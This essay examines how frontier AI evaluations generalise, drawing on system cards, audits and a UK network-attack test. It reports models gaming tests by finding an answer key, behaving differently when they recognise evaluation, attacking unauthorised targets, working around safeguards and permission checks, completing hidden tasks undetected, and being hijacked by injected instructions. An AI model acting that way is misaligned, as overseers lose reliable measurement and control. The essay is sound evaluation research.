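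OpenAI and Anthropic both state limits on some of their results. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model. It describes this as evidence about internal use, because its customers' tasks differ from its employees'. Sperrin and colleagues ask hospitals to draw the same distinction between the population a model was tested on and the one it is intended for. Anthropic tested whether its model could run a political influence campaign, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated models, and because the targets were simulated people.

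Most of the omissions are ordinary details. Neither developer's section states the languages of the questions, although Anthropic notes elsewhere in the card that Claude's output quality varies by language. A clinic in Lisbon can't tell from OpenAI's section whether the score of 64.7 applies to requests in Portuguese. OpenAI also doesn't state how much reasoning it allowed the model on HealthBench, though it reports this setting for several of its misbehaviour tests.

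Anthropic is inconsistent about the model version. It first says that it ran all of its risk evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that the model's refusals had lowered some scores, so several results on known weapons came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The virology test is one of the tests on known weapons, so a reader can't tell which version scored 0.58. The difference may be small, but the "version and tuning" field of a hospital's scope statement is meant to record this kind of detail.

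The same test can also produce different results when run with different software. Anthropic had recently updated its implementation of the virology test to support the reasoning settings of newer models.

| | Old implementation | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable when the threshold is far below both scores. But the update reversed the order of the two models, so we can't conclude from SecureBio's 61% and Anthropic's 58% that OpenAI's model is better at virology.

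Refusals make that comparison even harder. SecureBio left refused questions out of its calculation. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 49 right, its score is 61% by this method and 49% if refusals count as wrong. SecureBio says its scores describe the questions the model answered, "rather than the assistance available to users under production safeguards". The same problem arises with COMPOSER, the sepsis model that gives no score for unusual patients.

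SecureBio's report also shows why a product name is not enough to identify what someone tested. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the external biology filters off, the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. With the public product's full safeguards on, every variant refused every request. Both 2.1% and 100% are therefore accurate refusal rates for "GPT-6.2 Astra" from the same three weeks of testing.

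### How claims outgrow their tests

A developer can state a limit carefully in a system card and then omit it elsewhere. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted easier targets, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. Astra never attacked them, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning effort. In the system card, OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

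In its launch announcement, OpenAI described what appears to be the same test, reporting that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra "in 0% of cases". OpenAI doesn't mention the two planted services there or explain why Sol's figure differs from the 55.4% in the card, though a different reasoning effort is one possible reason. The number of runs also matters, because zero attacks in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

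Academic papers often go further and turn a result about one model into a claim about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, a preprint from May that they revised in September, measured how often this happens. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 records. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and education. It recorded which models each paper tested and whether the conclusion was about those models or AI as a class. For 4,766 papers, it also searched the full text for the test date and settings.

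After correcting for the reader's estimated errors, Gringras and Salahshoor concluded that 52.5% of abstracts generalised to AI as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). To illustrate the consequences, they invent an example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, without tools or extended reasoning, and write that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor or regulator reasonably believes it. Neither claim mentions that the test used GPT-4o mini without tools, much as the word "validated" leaves out the hospitals and the definition of sepsis.

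Readers who turn to the full paper often can't recover the missing conditions.

| Detail | Share of full papers that state it |
|---|---|
| When the researchers ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether extended reasoning was on or off, for models with that option | 21.2% |

An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which Gringras and Salahshoor describe, found better reporting in 159 medical papers from leading journals. Almost all (96.9%) gave the model version and about half gave the date, but only 6.3% stated whether the model had web access and 15.1% addressed the randomness of its answers. Journals can evidently get authors to report the version, but have had less success with the conditions under which the model produced its answers.

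*Frontier Lag* also reports that papers tend to test old models, but this second headline result is less secure. Gringras and Salahshoor scored each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared it with the best model available at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers gave no test date, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third as large. The difference may arise because authors who report dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would overstate the gap.

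The 52.5% depends on an AI model's reading of abstracts, though not on those dates. A human panel was not feasible for so many papers, and the researchers checked agreement between different AI models on a sample of 150. An abstract may also generalise more than the paper itself does. Nobody reran the tests with newer models, so the audit doesn't show how many of the broad claims are wrong, and a finding about GPT-4o mini might hold for every model since.

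### Tools, safeguards and new test material

Unreported conditions matter because they can change the results. In each of the four comparisons below, one condition changed while the model stayed the same.

| What changed | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Software connecting the model to the test | Unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with standard software, 99.9% with OpenAI's own |
| Test material | Writing attacks on known software flaws, GPT-6 Astra | 100% on the public test, 39% on a version rebuilt with newer flaws |
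| Safeguards | Tasks at a computer's command line, Claude 5.1 | 5.1 points lower with the public version's safeguards |
| Instructions | Office tasks with risky shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unintended harm in 18.8% of runs without a confirmation policy, 8.0% with one |

The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Buntz reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) that OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, while the benchmark's standard software did not. The lower score, from the standard software, is better for comparing developers because every model gets the same software. The higher score is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. Epic made a similar argument when it objected that Michigan had tested Epic's sepsis model without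 the usual tuning. In both cases, readers need to know which setup they will have.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the flaws and their solutions might have been in Astra's training data, so it built an internal version of the test dated June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is like a failed external validation. The new flaws may have been harder, so prior exposure need not explain the whole drop. But a reader who knew only the first score would have expected Astra to succeed on almost any flaw of this type. OpenAI deserves credit for running the second test, which resembles checking a hospital model on next year's patients.

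*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic listed scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the scores differed by 5.1 points because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company choosing Fable 5.1 for routine programming should therefore use Fable's score. Someone assessing what a criminal could do after disabling the safeguards should use the score for Mythos or for a helpful-only version.

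Instructions can have a larger effect than safeguards, but the size of the effect varies between models. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells a model when it must ask the user before acting, such as before a purchase. The policy reduced Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate of unintended harm was already low, and it fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer who measured the policy's benefit on Sol and assumed the same benefit for Astra would have greatly overestimated it. OpenAI reports results with and without the policy for every model.

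### Who is using the model

The virology and HealthBench scores come from tests without a user. In practice, a user has to ask a useful question, notice mistakes and act on the answer. Researchers seldom study this. A review by Chen and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 papers evaluating language models in medicine.

Anthropic's red teaming shows how much the same model's help can depend on the person using it. Experts used Mythos 5.1 to develop scenarios for a chemical or biological attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A third rated it 0, meaning that it added nothing to textbooks and a simple web search. Their ratings average 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time, but none of the three gave that rating. The biologists'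 median rating was also 2.

Anthropic also commissioned an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise, but five teams are too few to establish that. The result is also weak evidence about novices, because every team had a biologist with a doctorate and an expert at getting good answers from the model.

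A test with experts can overstate how much the model would help a novice. Anthropic's testers found that the model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures for yield and dose, and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A model's high score on written questions is therefore not enough to show that a beginner using it can do the lab work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that the models of late 2026 would make no difference,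 and a result that isn't statistically significant can hide a modest benefit. Citing the trial as proof that "AI doesn't help novices" would repeat the mistake made in the abstracts discussed in *Frontier Lag*.

### Repeated attempts and the choice of cases

A frontier model can answer the same question differently each time, so its evaluators have to choose how to score repeated attempts, much as a hospital chooses whether to count stays or alerts. The average over several attempts describes a typical answer, but a person who relies on the model every day may care more about whether it is right every time.

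Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do but don't show the minimum it does reliably.

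If a model must answer each question correctly on every try, how far its score falls with repeated tries depends on whether its errors are random. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would answer a given question correctly ten times in a row only 74% of the time. If it instead always failed on the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however often the researchers repeated them. Two models with the same single-try score can therefore differ greatly in reliability, and a buyer can't tell which kind a model card describes if it gives only the average, without the number of trials or the spread between them.

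An attacker may need only one success. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of whether hidden instructions, for example in a web page, can hijack an AI agent. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. Astra could then be described as resisting more than 99% of attacks or as failing in about one scenario in twelve. OpenAI states the number of attempts here, so readers can tell which claim the reported figure supports.

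The source of the cases also matters. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
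| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The system did about equally well on both sets, which is encouraging evidence that its accuracy doesn't depend on one type of case. Its lead shrank by 14 points mainly because the physicians did better on the typical cases. A hospital estimating the benefit for its own emergency department should start from 33 points, but that figure still comes from simulations. Real patients may forget symptoms, arrive with two illnesses at once or decline a test.

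Using new cases avoids contamination but can leave very few to test on. OpenAI's November system card includes a test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the test used 21 results from seven academics. None of the results are public yet, so models can't have memorised them. However, if a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly (67%), the 95% interval would run from roughly 45% to 83%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which is fair given how few results it uses.

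### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a sepsis model, a frontier model can sometimes tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and its behaviour may change as a result. In March 2026, Anthropic reported such a case with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was probably facing BrowseComp. It then found the answer key and used it, so its score no longer measured only the skill the test was designed to measure.

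In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) collected this and other published cases to work out which safety claims still hold in light of them. They ran no new experiments. They cite research in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity.

| Material | Share with internal signs that the model recognized a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | About 26% of problems |
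| A test of destructive coding | 16% |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to the research | Under 1% |

Models sometimes also write down their suspicion that they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognize tests silently much more often than they do so in writing. Their figures only weakly support this, because the 9% comes from a different test than the figure for silent recognition. Recognition also need not affect a result, since a model that recognizes a test may still respond as it would elsewhere.

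The strongest evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. Covert rule-breaking increased when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they added such reasoning. Their training against covert behaviour had reduced the misbehaviour they observed, but it had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

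Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions that resemble ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. More runs of the same test would not expose the error. They would only measure the 5% more precisely.

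Averaging results across test-like and ordinary conditions does not help either. With equal numbers of each, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use would score 50%, and so would a model that behaves well half of the time in both.

How much a model's ability to recognize tests weakens a claim depends on the kind of claim. If a model broke into a network during a test, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognized the test. A claim about how often something happens becomes less certain. A claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit can be the opposite of the truth, because a model that recognizes a test may suppress that behaviour. Anthropic's high virology scores are therefore fairly safe evidence of knowledge, while the finding of zero attacks on planted targets by Astra needs more support. OpenAI acknowledges this problem when it tells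 readers to weigh its alignment results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap". As Vishwarupe and colleagues summarize it, the report warns that current methods can give unreliable assessments of how models behave in the real world. This problem includes differences in users, tools and tasks between testing and deployment, as well as models recognizing when they are being tested, and hospitals would recognize most of it as a validation gap.

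Closing the gap is harder for test recognition than for the other conditions. Estimating the differential requires the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Some tests, such as an elaborate red-team scenario, have no ordinary version, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would label the claim undetermined in those cases. Developers can also monitor real use, which is the closest equivalent to a hospital's local validation. Anthropic did this internally and found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This figure covers real work, but it counts only what the monitors caught. Anthropic also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, so the true rate could be higher.

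## Writing a scope statement for a frontier model evaluation

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can do so despite the seven failures. If all ten attempts had failed, the institute could not have concluded that the model was incapable, because it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or another attempt.

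### Capability claims and safety claims

| Claim | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into this network | One genuine success | Evidence that the success was not the model's own |
| The model flags 60% of septic patients at this hospital | A large enough sample of those patients | A later sample with a clearly different share |
| The model cannot break into networks like this | Failure under every condition an attacker could arrange | One success under any of them |

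The hospital claim lies between the other two. It describes an average over a defined group of patients, so a single success or failure can't settle it.

The hardest claim to support is that a model cannot do something. If a model fails a hacking test in 12 of 12 runs, its true success rate on that test could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This calculation accounts only for chance, and an attacker may also have better software than the evaluators used. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap piece of connecting software closed the gap.

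Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow hacking tasks at least once, which is the right count for a claim about what it can do. On a separate set of challenges, it solved none in the "Elite" class. The same model later took control of a hardened simulated network in every run it completed, so the Elite result doesn't show that it can't defeat well-protected systems. The two tests used different targets, so both results can be correct.

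A claim that a model is safe for some use covers every request users will make, with whatever tools and safeguards they have. It also often concerns very rare events. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests get a dangerous answer, a tester would need about 30,000 requests from that use with no dangerous answers.

A hospital should therefore not rely on its sepsis model in untested conditions, but someone assessing a frontier model's danger should assume that the model might succeed in them. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-6 Astra, when it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. An assessor can raise a danger rating based on reasoning alone, but should lower it only on the basis of tests.

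### Objections to the hospital comparison

A sepsis model is meant for adults in hospital, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed population of users or tasks, so nobody can say what a test of the model as a whole should represent. But most decisions concern a particular use. A clinic in Lisbon that wants help answering patients knows roughly who writes to it, in which language and about what. It could test the model on a few hundred of its own past requests and ignore how well the model gives tax advice.

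The method used to forecast performance at a new site does not carry over to frontier model evaluations. The prediction interval for a fifth health system relied on treating the first four as a sample from a wider population of health systems. Developers choose benchmarks, often for their difficulty, so benchmarks are not a sample from any population of tasks. The spread of a model's scores on 20 benchmarks therefore gives no reliable range for its score on a new task. Reweighting the results by the expected mix of requests also fails if nobody knows that mix.

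Deliberate misuse is a stronger objection. Patients don't try to make a sepsis model miss them, but some users try to get past a frontier model's safeguards, and they keep using the methods that work. An average over typical requests is the wrong measure for this, but the scope statement can name the attackers it covers. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's code for developers of the most advanced models, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse a model when they test it. The code also defines one group of attackers in useful detail, though for protecting models from theft: about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for major attacks.

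An evaluator could describe the attacker in a misuse test in the same way, so that readers can compare the effort behind the test with the effort they fear from a real attacker. In the UK network test described below, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A budget of $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 such runs, and the institute made 12. Even with the attacker described, testers can't put a margin of error on attack methods that nobody has thought of, as a hospital can for patients it has not yet seen by sampling at random.

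Critics can also object that frontier models change within months. Hospital models change too, and the old results don't carry over to a new version. The EU Code lets developers skip part of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee materially different risks or know of any other difference that would materially increase risk. This exemption resembles the hospital category "inferred from similar sites". It is useful for a smaller or cheaper model, but it can't cover a more capable successor.

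Findings that a model failed also go out of date sooner than findings that it succeeded. If one version can carry out an attack, it is reasonable to presume that its successor can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. A failure supports no such presumption, so a finding that a model failed should expire when the next version appears, or sooner if someone writes better software for the current one.

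The last objection is that hospitals measure typical performance, while danger tests are meant to find the most a model can do. Testers deliberately remove safeguards and supply tools, so differing from ordinary use is not a flaw. But readers still need to know whether each difference from a real attack made the task easier or harder, so a scope statement for a danger test should include this information, which the hospital form does not require.

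A hospital can make an imprecise result more precise by using a larger sample, but a larger sample can't show how much better a frontier model would do with other tools. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to add a safety margin to allow for that possible improvement and for safeguards that might fail. The size of the margin is still a matter of judgement.

### What current standards and proposals ask for

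Appendix 3 of the EU Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the same three qualities. In the Code's glossary, external validity means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this, for example, by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is, but they could try to show it in some other way.

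Other parts of the Code are firmer. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must send a report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to cover:

- how the developer elicited and scored each relevant result, and how scores compare across versions and settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model
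- the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

The last item serves much the same purpose as the known failures and expiry date in a hospital's statement. Under the Code, a "model" can also have many versions, with different tools and safeguards, and generally includes the most advanced, least protected and most widely used ones.

Few people outside the AI Office will see the full report. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Those risks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the clinic in Lisbon would probably learn little about the model's medical accuracy. The people who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security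 Chapter* page. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the AI Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive.

McCaslin and colleagues introduced STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting model evaluations, starting with those for chemical and biological threats. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), STREAM sets criteria in six areas but excludes trials that compare people working with and without AI. *Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines for those trials. Under these guidelines, each study should specify the population, task, organisation and AI set-up to which its findings apply, and the further evidence needed to extend them. Evaluators could apply that instruction to almost any test.

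The guidelines set the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false discoveries but could cause trouble in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. If the effect is that AI helps novices make a weapon, about half of such trials would find "no significant difference" when the danger was real. The guidelines also call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, and in these tests readers should look at the upper end of the interval before the significance test.

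*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published results, marks what is missing, and traces each score to the exact test behind it. In the paper's example, the tool traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics benchmarks, to the model's accuracy on one part of one benchmark, as reported by one organisation.

The analysis covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover only the databases that the tool reads, so some of the missing settings may appear in developers'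 own documents. Even with a complete card, others could repeat a test exactly without learning whether it resembles their own use.

None of these standards specifies what should happen when the evidence doesn't cover a use. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that an institution write a "Validity Case" before it relies on an AI system for decisions about people, such as hiring or medical care. The institution would state its exact claim, the evidence for it and the limits within which the claim applies. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions the claim had affected. For a language model, the limits would have to include the tasks, users, languages, interface, tools and version tested.

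Mukundan and colleagues build partly on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's playbook for managing AI risks distinguishes whether a test measures the right thing from whether the result applies elsewhere. It also recommends documenting assumptions and responding when someone uses a system outside the conditions it was validated in. The guidance is close to what a hospital needs, but it is voluntary.

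### A statement for the UK network test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results from the institute's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the easier network that Claude Mythos Preview completed, it has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, and its median was 15.4 hours.

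The institute disclosed its test conditions in unusual detail. The table draws on the institute's own account and two summaries, Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The last column gives the likely direction of each difference.

| Condition | In the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Easier than for a member of the public using the released model |
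| Defenders | Automated protection, but no person or AI responding | Easier than against a company with a security team |
| Starting access | More than intended because of a set-up error, but no login credentials | Easier than starting from outside |
| State of the systems | Updates from before September 2026; some Windows protections off | Easier than against a fully updated network |
| Network | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
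| Internet access | Off | Harder |
| Human help | None | Harder than for an attacker who guides the model |

A claim that stays within these conditions could read:

With its cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research systems on one small simulated company network. It succeeded in all 12 runs in November 2026, at a median cost of $168. It had no human help and no login credentials, but it started with some internal access, and nobody was defending the network.

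Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a capability. They imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The institute tested this version for only four days, from November 10 to 13. That was long enough to show that the model could succeed, but failures over the same period would have been weak evidence that it could not. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

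The result also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support the rating, particularly the criterion on novel attacks. But it tested only one simulated network, and more runs there could not satisfy the criterion on many real systems. Because of the set-up error, the models may also have skipped part of the work of getting in, which weakens the evidence that they can carry out an attack from start to finish.

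The test provides no evidence that a member of the public could do the same with the released model, which has safeguards. It also doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection, since nobody was watching. The institute did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish that it is incapable. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that more time, a larger budget or different prompts might have changed the outcome.

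A company's security staff can still act on the narrow claim, because it gives them good reason to doubt that a well-configured network with automated protection is enough to stop such a model. They would need a different test to learn how much a monitoring team would help.

### Which further tests would widen the claim

| Wider claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Test to add |
|---|---|
| It can break in from outside | The same network with the set-up error corrected |
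| It can succeed against active defenders | The same network with a security team that can respond |
| It can compromise many kinds of company network | Several networks from different builders, some with cloud services and simulated staff |
| It makes human attackers more capable | A randomised trial on simulated networks, with and without the model |
| The released version will not help attackers do this | The public version, with testers of stated skill and budget trying to get past its safeguards |

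The institute already plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. This test should come first because a typical run costs a few hundred dollars or less and only one condition changes. If the model still succeeded from outside, the institute could remove the qualification about starting access. If it failed, the institute would keep the original claim and know that the extra access probably mattered.

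Adding defenders would be more useful to companies, but they would learn little from a single pass or fail about which defences work. The US Department of Energy has a tool called Stormbreaker that can vary one component of a test at a time, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. Testers could likewise add one defence at a time and record where GPT-6.2 Astra first fails. That limit would apply only to the tools and budget they used, and they would have to find it again for the next version.

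The safety claim in the last row would remain the weakest, however well the test went. Even if 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards failed, testers could report only that people with a stated skill and budget had not succeeded by a certain date.
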